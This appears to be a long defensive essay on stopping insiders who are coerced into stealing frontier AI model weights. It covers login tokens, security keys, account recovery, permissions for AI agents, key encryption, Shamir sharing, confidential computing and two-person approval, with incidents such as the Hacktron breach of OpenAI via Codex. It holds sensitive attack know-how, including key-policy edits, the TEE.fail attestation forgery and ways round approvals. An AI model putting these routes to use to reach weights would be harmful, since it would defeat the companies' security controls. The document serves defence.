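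The 60-second rule works only if the clock runs from the last touch, since an attacker could otherwise keep a stolen token alive by sending a command every minute. The server also has to stop transfers that are still running when the time is up. Even then, malicious software on the laptop gets another 60 seconds of access each time the engineer touches her key. At 100 touches a day, the attacker could have up to 100 minutes of access, though only while she is working.

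Repeated touches slow engineers down. An engineer who works on a server for six hours and touches her key every minute will do so 360 times. At three seconds each, that takes 18 minutes a day, or 15 hours a day across a team of 50. The habit may be a worse problem than the delay, because someone who touches a key 360 times a day will stop reading the requests and can approve a malicious one by mistake, as with repeated push approvals.

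RAND's strict rule makes sense for a small number of systems. An engineer reading error messages can work in a session of several hours if that session can't reach the weights. Anything that can read the weights or change their protection should follow the strict rule. If engineers have to touch their keys all day on those systems, the company should build a narrower tool for routine work before it relaxes the rule.

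Short sessions also make coercion a little harder. With an eight-hour token, an attacker only has to force the engineer to touch her key once and can then work alone. If each step needs another touch, the attacker has to keep her cooperating for as long as the theft takes, which gives her and her colleagues longer to raise the alarm.

### Stolen sessions at OpenAI

The Hacktron incident at OpenAI shows how much an attacker can reach with credentials issued after login. On July 25, 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a security firm, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that they combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with an error in its single sign-on system. Until OpenAI fixed the error, anyone who logged in to the forum, including staff, could have lost control of their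 ChatGPT account and of Codex, the company's coding agent.

One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code. The researchers used it to propose a change in the company's main internal repository, which proved they had access, and then stopped. Dünya's *Üç araştırmacı Claude ile OpenAI’nin sistemine girdi* reports that the change was a harmless edit to a documentation file and that the researchers said they had not downloaded source code. The article adds that nothing indicates they took model weights or trade secrets.

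Security keys probably would not have prevented the OpenAI breach. India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* explains that the researchers obtained login tokens from people who signed in through the forum, and that those tokens also opened ChatGPT and Codex. An employee could have used a security key correctly and still lost the account, because the researchers took the token issued after login. The published accounts don't describe how the affected employees logged in.

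A token for a help forum should give access only to that forum. India TV News reports that OpenAI later reduced what the forum's tokens could do and revoked the affected sessions. Tying tokens to each employee's laptop might also have helped, but restricting what a token can access limits the damage even when the token works on any machine.

OpenAI confirmed the fix about 14 hours after the first report and about seven hours after the researchers stopped testing. That is quick, but the researchers had told OpenAI about the problem. A thief would not have, and might have had much longer. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the flaw on its own side only, and said its reward programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. According to Zhang's *Partnering with OpenAI*, the company has since hired Hacktron to look for more vulnerabilities, prioritising connections to third-party services.

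### The life of a security key

A company also has to look after the devices themselves, from purchase until their owners leave. For people with privileged access, a sound procedure would run as follows:

1. Order keys from the manufacturer or an authorised dealer. Record each serial number, check that the firmware has no known flaw, and lock up the stock.
2. Enrol each person face to face. Check their identity document, have a colleague who knows them confirm who they are, and let them choose a PIN in private. The system should accept only serial numbers from the company's own stock.
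3. Register a spare at the same appointment, so that a lost key doesn't force anyone to make an exception.
4. Store the spare in a sealed, numbered envelope in a guarded office. Check the seals regularly, and alert the security team whenever someone logs in with a spare.
5. Give staff one number to call, at any hour, if a key is lost or stolen. Don't punish honest reports.
6. Revoke the lost key at the identity provider and on any server that keeps its own list. End the owner's sessions and cancel their certificates at the same time, because deleting a key doesn't cancel tokens that already exist.
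7. Replace the key in person, with the same checks as at enrolment. Tell the owner and their manager through contact details that were on file before the request.
8. When someone leaves, disable their account first, then revoke both keys and collect them. Hand over any programs they were responsible for.

Mailing keys to staff costs less than enrolling staff in person. Sending the PIN separately, as in W3C's example, is reasonable for most employees but too weak for those who can access the model weights. Someone who controls an employee's home can take both the parcel and the PIN, and would then hold a valid key registered by the company.

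A spare key needs as much protection as the main key because it opens the same account. If an engineer keeps her spare in a drawer at home, an attacker can force her to hand it over and tell her to keep using the main one. She still has her usual key at work, so no one has a reason to report a loss. Keeping spares at the office makes this harder, but an engineer who loses her key while travelling can't log in until she returns. For access to model weights, that delay is usually acceptable.

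When an employee leaves, revoking their security keys matters more than collecting them, since a key that no system recognises can't log in to anything. Outside services are easy to miss. Obsidian Security, which sells protection for online business software, warns that some services, including OpenAI, Slack and Zoom, let people link an additional login to an account, and that employees may be able to use it after they leave. A company should therefore close accounts inside each service as well as at the identity provider.

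### Why a phone reset weakens every login

Account recovery is another way of logging in, and an attacker will choose whichever way is easier. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the security key and a 1 in 5 chance of talking the help desk into a reset. The attacker's chance of getting in is then 1 in 5, and buying better keys won't reduce it.

Clorox, the American cleaning-products company, described such a failure in a lawsuit filed in July 2025. It alleged that in August 2023 a criminal phoned its help desk, which the IT company Cognizant ran, and pretended to be an employee. According to the complaint, which quotes from the calls, Cognizant's staff gave the caller a new password and reset the additional login checks without verifying who was calling. The attacker then disrupted Clorox's network, and the company put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant denied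 responsibility and said Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity.

These are one side's allegations, but they show why the login method may not matter. If the help desk can replace an account's security key with a password, a caller only has to persuade the help desk to do so.

OpenAI's support staff can't recover accounts for customers who choose its strictest security setting, so those customers have to store their recovery keys safely, according to OffSeq's *OpenAI Rolls Out Advanced Security for ChatGPT Accounts* (2026). An attacker therefore can't get into these accounts by deceiving or threatening support staff. An employer still needs a way to let an engineer who has lost two keys back in, but it can deny phone support staff the power to restore privileged access.

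A phone call reporting a lost key should be enough for the help desk to suspend an engineer's account, since a false report would interrupt her work for only a few hours. Restoring access should be harder. She should have to appear in person with identification, or visit a partner's office if she works far away. A video call is a poor substitute now that attackers can imitate faces and voices. An attacker could still force her to ask for a new key, but she would have to go into a guarded office, where a colleague could speak to her alone.

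Help-desk staff who can reset accounts have privileged access themselves, and an attacker might threaten them instead of an engineer. Resetting the account of anyone who can access the weights should therefore require a second person's approval. The company should also test the process by having someone call and ask for an exception.

### Credentials for programs and AI agents

Programs also need to log in, and they do so through service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. A training job has to read data, and an inference server has to load the weights after a restart. Nobody is there to touch a security key, so companies have often stored a password or API key for the program in a file. Anyone who can read the file can use that credential, which may work for years.

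Workload identity replaces the stored secret. The platform that runs a program checks which program it is and which machine it is on, then issues a credential that lasts for minutes. The program gets a new one before the old one expires. A copied credential soon stops working, and an attacker can't renew it without controlling the program or the platform. This makes the platform's administrators more important, because they can decide which programs receive which identities.

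Each service account should have permission for only one job. For example, the program that loads weights onto an inference server needs to read one model, but not to send files anywhere else. Every account should also have a named human owner who regularly confirms that the program still needs its access. When the owner leaves, the company assigns another or shuts the account down. The owner should not be able to widen the program's permissions alone, because that would give an attacker another reason to threaten them.

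AI agents complicate this because they often act for a particular person and choose their own steps. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to trace a fault overnight. If it uses her session token, it has all her permissions, and nobody can tell its commands from hers in the logs. The agent should have its own identity, a record of who started it, and only the permissions that the task needs and the engineer already has. Those permissions should expire when the task ends.

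The Hacktron incident shows the danger of linking an agent to an employee's other accounts. The researchers didn't have to log in to the code repository, because the employee's Codex account was already connected to it. rootxharsh and colleagues note that people can also connect their email and Slack, so one stolen session may give an attacker access to several systems.

An agent can stop and ask its owner to touch the security key again before it does anything sensitive. It should ask right before the action, not at the start of the task. Otherwise, an attacker could force an engineer to approve one vague instruction in the evening, and the agent would keep working through the night without the attacker having to coerce anyone further. Agents work fast and could ask for hundreds of approvals a day, so it is better to keep most agents away from sensitive actions altogether.

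### Connected business software and the Cathedral incident

Outside suppliers also hold machine credentials. When a company connects a supplier's product to Slack or a customer database, the product receives a credential that may last indefinitely. In May 2026, the software company Mintlify responded to a security incident at Composio, which handled some of its connections to other services. The incident might have exposed user credentials. Mintlify switched off the affected features, revoked its own credentials linked to Composio and tried to revoke its customers'. It reported no sign that anyone had compromised its own systems. A company can respond this quickly only if it knows which suppliers hold its credentials and how to revoke them.

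In the autumn of 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software. Cathedral's researchers were taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find vulnerabilities. Their AI agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, which cites The Washington Post's reporting on a draft of Cathedral's report.

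Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic said the researchers did not get access to customers' messages, the models' answers, program code or weights. The researchers turned to the outside tools only after spending several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. This suggests the outside tools were easier to attack, though a few days of testing by one team is limited evidence that Anthropic's own systems are strong.

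The two companies disagree about how serious the incident was. Anthropic said Cathedral exaggerated the national security consequences and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal practice. Both had an interest in how the incident was portrayed. Cathedral sells security services to the government, and the news broke within hours of Anthropic's filing to go public, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He said connecting outside applications to company systems is an acute problem across the industry, but Anthropic could have done better.

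The public statements don't show whether security keys were relevant. Neither company is reported to have said that an employee's login was stolen or that a key failed. The companies describe flaws in their suppliers' software, which can expose data without anyone logging in as an employee, so a stricter login rule for staff might have made no difference. Limiting what each supplier's product could read would have reduced the loss, however the researchers got in.

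Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also disconnected the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and found no sign that anyone else had exploited them.

Although nobody reached the weights, the exposed records would help someone plan coercion. An attacker could use salary details to guess who is short of money, and messages about advanced models to identify who works on them. Staff who can reach the weights are easier to threaten if an attacker can find their names in a sales or personnel system, so those systems need stricter protection than their ordinary business use would require.

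## Keeping the decryption keys out of any one person's hands

An attacker who gets past the login and copies the encrypted weights can't use them without the decryption key, the secret number that turns the files back into readable weights. But the attacker can still threaten someone who controls that key, so the company has to make sure no employee can hand it over alone. It can lock the key inside a device, divide it among several people, or release it only to machines that run approved code.

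### How one key protects another

At SL2, RAND calls for at least 256-bit encryption, which has too many possible keys for anyone to guess the right one. It also calls for keeping the keys in a key management system, so that none are stored in a readable file. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from US and allied security agencies, recommends storing the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses cryptographic keys without revealing them.

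HSMs are too slow to encrypt terabytes of weights themselves. Companies therefore use envelope encryption, in which one key protects the weights and another protects that key:

1. A program generates a random data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The program sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with a master key that never leaves the device.
3. The program stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the readable copy.
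4. When a model server needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to the HSM. The key management system checks that the server has permission, and the HSM decrypts the data key and returns it over a protected connection.
5. The server uses the data key to decrypt the weights into its memory.

Someone who steals a disk gets encrypted weights and an encrypted data key, and can't decrypt either. The company can change its master key quickly, because it only has to re-encrypt a 32-byte data key, not terabytes of weights. Each model should have its own data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also advises against protecting too many copies of a model with one master key, since anyone who compromised that key might be able to decrypt them all.

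The encrypted files still need guarding, because a thief can keep a copy for years and wait for a flaw in the encryption or a chance to threaten someone who controls the key. Envelope encryption also leaves the weights exposed at step 5, because an administrator with full control of the server may be able to copy them from its memory.

### Who can change the policy

An HSM can keep its master key secret and still decrypt a model for an attacker who has the right permission. The company therefore has to know who can request decryption and who can edit the policy that lists the people and programs allowed to request it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit this policy can in effect decrypt the weights.

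In one example, an attacker takes over an administrator's account at a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which master key protects them, and edits the key's policy to give themselves permission to use it. An attacker could achieve the same result by coercing the administrator. A company might report that no employee has permission to decrypt its best model, even though a dozen administrators could grant themselves that permission in a minute.

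| Who | What they could do under threat | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who controls a model server | Use the server's permission to get the data key | Release the key only to approved code |
| Administrator of the key policy | Add an account the attacker controls | Require several approvals for any change, and alert the security team |
| Administrator of the cloud account | Take over the policy administrator's role | Put that role under the same approval rule |
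| HSM administrator | Restore a backup of the master key on another device | Divide the backup among several people |
| Cloud provider's staff | Get around the policy from inside the provider | Run the key system outside the provider's control |

Different people should control the encrypted files and the key policy, so that threatening one administrator doesn't give an attacker both. The system should also log every decryption. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system offline until a server needs to load the weights. This stops an attacker from quietly making a request overnight, but it also means the company can't restart a failed server automatically.

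Moving the key system out of the cloud protects it from the provider's staff but gives the company more to build and defend. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as a difficult engineering task, because the company could make mistakes both in storing keys and in checking who may use them. A company without a strong security team may be safer using a cloud provider's system and tightly controlling policy changes.

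### Dividing a key with Shamir secret sharing

The master key needs a backup because an HSM can fail. If one person keeps the backup, an attacker can get around the HSM by threatening that person. Shamir secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them are enough to rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The method uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. The company picks a random number from 0 to 16, in this case 5, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

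f(x) = 11 + 5x mod 17

Each person receives one point on the line:

- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21 mod 17 = 4
- f(3) = 26 mod 17 = 9

Two points determine a line, so the people with shares 16 and 4 can combine them to recover the secret. They calculate the slope as 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, f(0) = 16 − 5 = 11.

A single share doesn't narrow down the secret at all. The person with f(1) = 16 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 16 modulo 17. If the secret were 3, the slope would be 13, and if it were 0, the slope would be 16. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the company picked the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. Cutting a key in half would be worse, because anyone with one half would only have to guess the other half.

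Real systems replace 17 with a number large enough for a 256-bit key. To require k shares, they replace the line with a curve that has k − 1 random coefficients:

f(x) = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ mod p

The basic method doesn't detect a false share. If the second person claims 5 instead of 4, the calculation gives 10, and nobody can tell who lied. A threatened person could give a false share to stall, but the attacker will find out when the weights fail to decrypt. Companies usually want a version that checks each share, because a mistake or sabotage could otherwise make a legitimate recovery fail.

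### Using the shares without rebuilding the key

Rebuilding a key from its shares puts the complete key on one machine. Whoever controls that machine can copy the key, so an attacker may only have to threaten the operator and wait for the share holders to arrive. The machine should be offline and several people should watch its use, but the weakness remains while the complete key is there.

Threshold cryptography avoids this by letting the holders' devices use their shares separately. In the example above, the secret equals twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. Suppose that unlocking a particular data key requires raising a number C to the power of the secret, in a system where powers of C repeat every 17 steps. One device calculates C¹⁶ and the other calculates C⁴. A computer combines the results:

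(C¹⁶)² ÷ C⁴ = C²⁸ = C¹¹

The computer now has C¹¹, which unlocks this data key, but it never had the secret 11 or either share. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work back from these results to the secret.

Threshold cryptography protects the master key, but the data key that the master key unlocks still ends up on a server. The scheme also fails against coercion if the devices answer every request automatically, because one threatened engineer can then obtain all the partial results. An independent person or system has to check each request before a device approves it.

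*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the March draft of the SL5 Task Force's standard, would require two people to authorise sensitive operations on the most important models and the keys that protect them. A company could enforce this by dividing the key or by using an approval system. Dividing the key is harder to bypass, because an administrator may be able to switch off approval software but can't calculate a missing share of the key.

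People can't approve every restart of a busy service, so a company's model servers need a way to get their decryption keys automatically. The company can reserve the divided key for rare tasks, such as restoring the master key after a failure or moving it to a new HSM.

### Choosing the number of shares

A higher threshold makes theft harder and loss more likely. Suppose five people hold shares, any three can recover the key, and each person is unavailable 10% of the time. Recovery fails if three, four or five are unavailable at once:

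10(0.1³)(0.9²) + 5(0.1⁴)(0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Shares a thief needs | Lost shares that destroy the backup | Chance that too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 8.1% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.3% |

An attacker may also want to destroy the backup, and a high threshold makes this easier. If recovery requires four of five shares, an attacker who makes two holders destroy theirs leaves the company without a usable backup. This loss is permanent, whereas an unavailable holder usually causes only a delay.

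The percentages apply only if people are absent independently of one another. The real risk of loss is much higher if all five holders go to the same conference, or if they keep their shares in one building and it burns down. The risk of theft is also higher if one attacker can threaten several colleagues at once. For most companies, 3 of 5 is a reasonable start, with holders in different teams and places. A company that can find seven reliable people gets better protection against both theft and loss with 4 of 7.

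### Key ceremonies, storage and replacement

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which a company creates its master key and divides the backup into shares. Participants check one another's identities and confirm that the HSM is genuine and its seals are intact. The HSM generates the key in an offline room and writes each share to a separate smart card, protected by a PIN that the card's holder sets in private. Witnesses follow the script, record every step and sign the record. Before the company relies on the key, the holders use their cards to restore it on a spare HSM and check that it can decrypt a test file.

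The ceremony matters because an administrator who sets up the HSM alone could keep an extra copy of the key, which would defeat the purpose of dividing the official backup.

Like spare security keys, the cards should not be kept in anyone's home. The company should store each card in a numbered, tamper-evident bag in a guarded safe, with the safes at different sites. Opening a safe should require someone other than the card's holder. The company should also keep the list of holders confidential, although colleagues will probably know some of the names.

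Regular practice reveals problems before an emergency does. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, holds ceremonies to use one of that system's most important keys. It had to postpone a ceremony in February 2020 because a safe wouldn't open.

When a holder leaves or reports a threat, the company should replace everyone's shares. The devices can do this without rebuilding the secret. In the earlier example, they could add points from a random line that starts at zero, such as 3x. Adding 3, 6 and 9 to the old shares gives 2, 10 and 1 modulo 17. These lie on the line 11 + 8x, so the secret is still 11. An old share no longer works with a new one. For example, combining the old 16 with the new 10 gives 5 instead of 11.

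Old shares still work with each other, so the holders have to destroy them. If an attacker may already have enough shares to rebuild the master key, the company needs a new master key and new shares. If the attacker may also have unlocked the data keys, the company has to replace those and encrypt the weights again. None of this protects files that the attacker has already copied along with their encrypted data key, because the old master key can still decrypt that data key. A company should therefore replace shares as soon as a holder reports a threat, without waiting to find out whether it was serious.

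### Releasing the key only to approved code

With confidential computing, a server can routinely get the data key without a person releasing it. The server processes the weights in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the server's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read. Before this environment gets the key, it has to prove which program it is running, a process called attestation. This differs from a security key's attestation, which identifies the make and model of a login device.

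In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the release works as follows:

1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware calculates hashes of its software.
2. The environment creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes and the temporary public key.
4. The environment sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key management system.
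5. The key management system checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved programs.
6. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
7. Only the protected environment has the private key needed to open the reply. It decrypts the weights and runs the model.

No employee ever sees the data key. An engineer with full control of the server can restart or disconnect it, but if she changes the program so that it copies the weights, the hashes change and the key management system will not release the key.

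RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. RAND includes it in SL4 when available, with three conditions:

- The trusted execution environment must protect against physical attacks.
- The environment must generate the key that encrypts the weights and be the only place that stores it.
- The environment must run only signed code that the company has specified and audited in advance. That code may output the model's response but not the weights or the key.

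Storing the key in an outside management system, as in the steps above, doesn't meet the storage condition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 effectively requires the key system to run inside the protected environment. This is hard to build because some of these environments have no permanent storage. A key held only in encrypted memory is lost when the environment shuts down, so the system would have to run continuously.

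### What current AI chips can protect

AI models run mainly on accelerators, chips built to do many calculations in parallel, so the protected environment has to include them. Nvidia's accelerators support confidential computing together with a protected environment on the server's main processor, such as one from Intel or AMD. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. They want future accelerators to do both themselves, so that a compromised server can't interfere.

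VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin systems use encryption across a whole rack of linked chips. It also cites December 2025 research that found 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing. Companies adopt it for many purposes, such as protecting customer data, so this figure doesn't show how many could keep model weights from a state-backed insider.

Approved code can still leak weights if an attacker combines harmless operations in a harmful order. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current systems cannot prevent this. One experimental design, Ascend-CC, makes the accelerator check the sequence of tasks. A company could instead allow only larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole, though this would complicate the engineering.

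The largest gap is physical. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe an attack they disclosed in October 2025, which uses a device placed between a server and its memory to record the data passing between them. They built the device for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

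The recorded data was encrypted, but the same data at the same memory location always produced the same scrambled value, so the researchers could build a dictionary of these values and match later readings against it. They used this method on a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date and extracted a key that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. With that key, they could forge reports for unprotected programs. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer as their own.

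Chuang and colleagues tested blockchain services and tools for running AI applications, not an AI company's model servers. The attack still threatens model weights, because a key management system that accepts a forged report will send the data key to the attacker. The attack requires physical access and control of the server's operating system, so a remote thief can't carry it out alone. A coerced data-centre technician could provide the physical access.

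The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change its position that they are out of scope. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier physical attacks on servers with an older type of memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to provide a fix because it also considers such attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

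The vendors' position is consistent with their documentation, but it means these products don't meet RAND's condition on physical attacks. Confidential computing is still worth using because it can stop an administrator without physical access to the server. The company has to provide the physical protection itself, with guarded rooms and supervised technicians. It can also release decryption keys only to individual processors it has installed in those rooms, so that an attacker can't obtain them by forging a report with a key extracted from another machine.

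### Who can approve new code

If the key goes only to approved programs, an attacker will threaten the people who approve them. Suppose a coerced engineer adds a few lines of code that slowly send out the weights, and a colleague approves the new version without noticing them. The server will then correctly report that it is running approved code, and the key management system will release the key.

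Securing the build system, which turns source code into a finished program, matters as much as reviewing the code, because an attacker who controls that system can insert code that no reviewer saw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which separate teams compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs. An attacker would then have to compromise every team's build system. The company should also use as little outside software as possible in the protected environment, because a flaw in that software could also expose the weights.

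Companies should routinely remove retired versions of a program from the approved list. If a company replaces a flawed program but leaves the old version on the list, an attacker can run the old version and exploit the flaw to reach the key. The list should also never include a version that runs in debug mode, which lets engineers inspect a program's memory.

These approvals can be rare. The protected program mainly loads a model and runs it, so the same version can serve many models and may not need frequent changes. If it changes only a few times a year, a company can have several people review each change slowly and carefully. Research code changes much more often. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding in the areas that hold the most important weights and require all code there to be tested and signed, which would slow down researchers who are used to trying an idea immediately.

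### Irrecoverable keys at SL5

At SL5, RAND proposes specialised devices, similar to HSMs, that store the weights themselves and run the model. They would allow limited further training but have no function for exporting the weights, so no group of employees could extract them even by working together. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. In its specification, RAND also mistakenly calls for Level 6 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

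RAND's SL5 benchmark also rules out any alternative way to recover the keys that protect the weights. If staff lose the password or security key that gives access, the data are permanently lost. This helps against coercion because no one, including the head of security, has an emergency recovery power that an attacker could force them to use.

This policy, read strictly, forbids the divided backup described above. A company could stay closer to it by making the shares the only way to use the key. Suppose there are five shares, any three of which are enough to use the key. Each has a 2% chance of being permanently lost in a year, and nobody replaces lost shares until the year ends. The chance of losing the key is then about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a key that depends on a single device with the same 2% risk. The real risk would be higher if a software fault or a fire could destroy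 several shares at once.

A company that loses the only key to a finished model may have to pay for the whole training run again, and may not get exactly the same model. It can reduce this risk by keeping another encrypted copy at a separate site under a different key, but that gives an attacker another copy to target and more people to threaten. An irrecoverable key makes sense for a copy that the company could replace. Before using one for the only copy of its best model, a company should show through repeated recovery drills that the people who hold shares of the key can reliably use it.

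## Requiring several people to approve a sensitive action

Dividing a decryption key stops any one holder from giving it away, but an attacker may not need the key if a coerced engineer can make a server copy the weights elsewhere. Multi-party authorization extends the same protection to actions by requiring more than one person to approve them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, warns that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

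Requiring several people to approve a sensitive action works well against an attacker who controls one person. It works much less well if the attacker can threaten two people at once, or if approvers agree to whatever a colleague asks.

### Which actions need approval

A company should keep the list of actions that need several approvals short, because people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. Each action in the table could expose the weights or weaken their protection, so it needs a second person, unlike restarting a service or reading error messages. The approvals for copying weights and changing access code follow RAND's benchmarks.

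| Action | What the approver should see | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | The model, destination and number of copies | Several people, including a senior executive |
| Changing the code that controls access to weights | Every changed line, in the version that will run | At least two people |
| Granting or extending a permission | The account, the system and the end date | Someone outside the requester's team |
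| Using break-glass access | The fault, and what the emergency account can do | A second engineer on call, with an immediate alert to the security team |
| Changing the approval rule or the list of approvers | The old and new versions | More people than the rule normally requires |

Companies can easily forget the last row, but an administrator who can lower the number of approvals from two to one can bypass the approval requirements in all the other rows.

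RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the approval of security-related code, and describes three ways someone could. The software may have a "force submit" button for urgent changes, which lets anyone allowed to use it make a change without a second person's approval. Someone may also be able to edit the files directly without using the approval tool, or the tool may have a flaw.

Physical access needs a similar rule. At SL4, RAND wants guards and digital systems to stop any one or two people from reaching the protected servers without further approval. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that house the protected network.

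### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer has to copy a model to a new group of inference servers. A well-designed system would handle her request as follows:

1. The engineer enters the exact action, including the model, the destination and the number of copies. She also states the purpose.
2. The system checks that she may make this request and selects an approver from another team.
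3. The approver sees the action as the system will carry it out, not just the engineer's description. He compares it with something she doesn't control, such as the data-centre team's schedule for the new servers, and calls her if anything is unclear.
4. Both of them sign this exact request with their security keys, so changing the destination afterwards would invalidate both signatures.
5. The server that holds the weights checks that the signatures are valid, recent and from two different people. It then makes the copy itself, so the engineer never handles the files.
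6. The system logs both names, the purpose, the action and the result where neither person can edit them.

Step 3 matters most against coercion. An attacker can give the engineer a plausible story, and she knows the company well enough to improve it. If the approver only reads her explanation, his decision depends on how convincing it is. By checking the schedule, he may discover that no new servers are planned.

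Step 5 prevents the engineer from bypassing the approval tool. If the tool only recorded that two people agreed and left the engineer to copy the files herself, she could copy them without asking, or get approval and then send them somewhere else.

### What AI companies say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail on this control. Its *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) called for "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to the most important systems. Staff would have to ask a co-worker for temporary access and give a business reason. The paper compared this to a vault that needs two people with two keys. It said major technology companies already widely used the method and smaller AI companies could afford it too.

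By May 2025, Anthropic was applying this rule to temporary access to weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes safeguards for code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure: extra reviews of some changes, required cryptographic signatures, and named teams responsible for the most critical parts. These controls are narrower than the 2023 proposal, which covered every system involved in building and running a model.

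The published control approves temporary access, which is less strict than approving one exact action. If that access lets an engineer run several commands, an attacker could have her request it for a genuine repair and then use the remaining time to steal data. A limit on outbound data would still slow the theft.

Anthropic's 2025 report lists coercing employees among the attacks it considered. It says two-party control makes it less likely that one compromised account will expose the weights. It does not claim that the control would stop a coerced engineer with access to the weights, a threat the company excludes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading developers have acknowledged that their current defences do not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with foreign intelligence services.

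Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to at least the same level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. The new policy has no fixed list of controls, so anyone judging Anthropic's defences should ask whether the company still uses two-party control, and on which systems.

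Other companies' public policies give outsiders less to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that securing model weights is a common commitment, but a company can make that commitment without promising to require two people's approval before anyone copies the weights. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of the controls could help a malicious insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* therefore proposes that companies give most of this evidence to regulators in confidence.

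### The odds of coercing enough people

Suppose an attacker tries to coerce everyone who can take part in an approval, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. The 5% is purely illustrative, because nobody knows the real figure. If n people can take part and the action needs k of them, including the requester, the chance that the attacker gets enough people is:

P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

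C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For any two of ten people, it is easier to start from 1 and subtract the chances of coercing nobody and exactly one person:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10(0.05)(0.95⁹) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6%

The table also shows the results for a 20% chance, since a capable attacker may do better than 5%.

| Who can carry out the action | Attacker's chance if each attempt succeeds 5% of the time | If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time |
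|---|---|---|
| One designated person | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of ten | 40% | 89% |
| Two named people together | 0.25% | 4% |
| Any two of ten | 8.6% | 62% |
| Any three of ten | 1.2% | 32% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 5.8% |

The number of people who can approve matters as much as the number of approvals required. If each person independently has a 5% chance of being successfully coerced, the chance that at least two out of ten can be coerced is 8.6%. A two-person rule with ten possible approvers is therefore weaker than trusting one designated person. A company that introduces two-person approval but lets anyone in the engineering department approve may make coercion easier.

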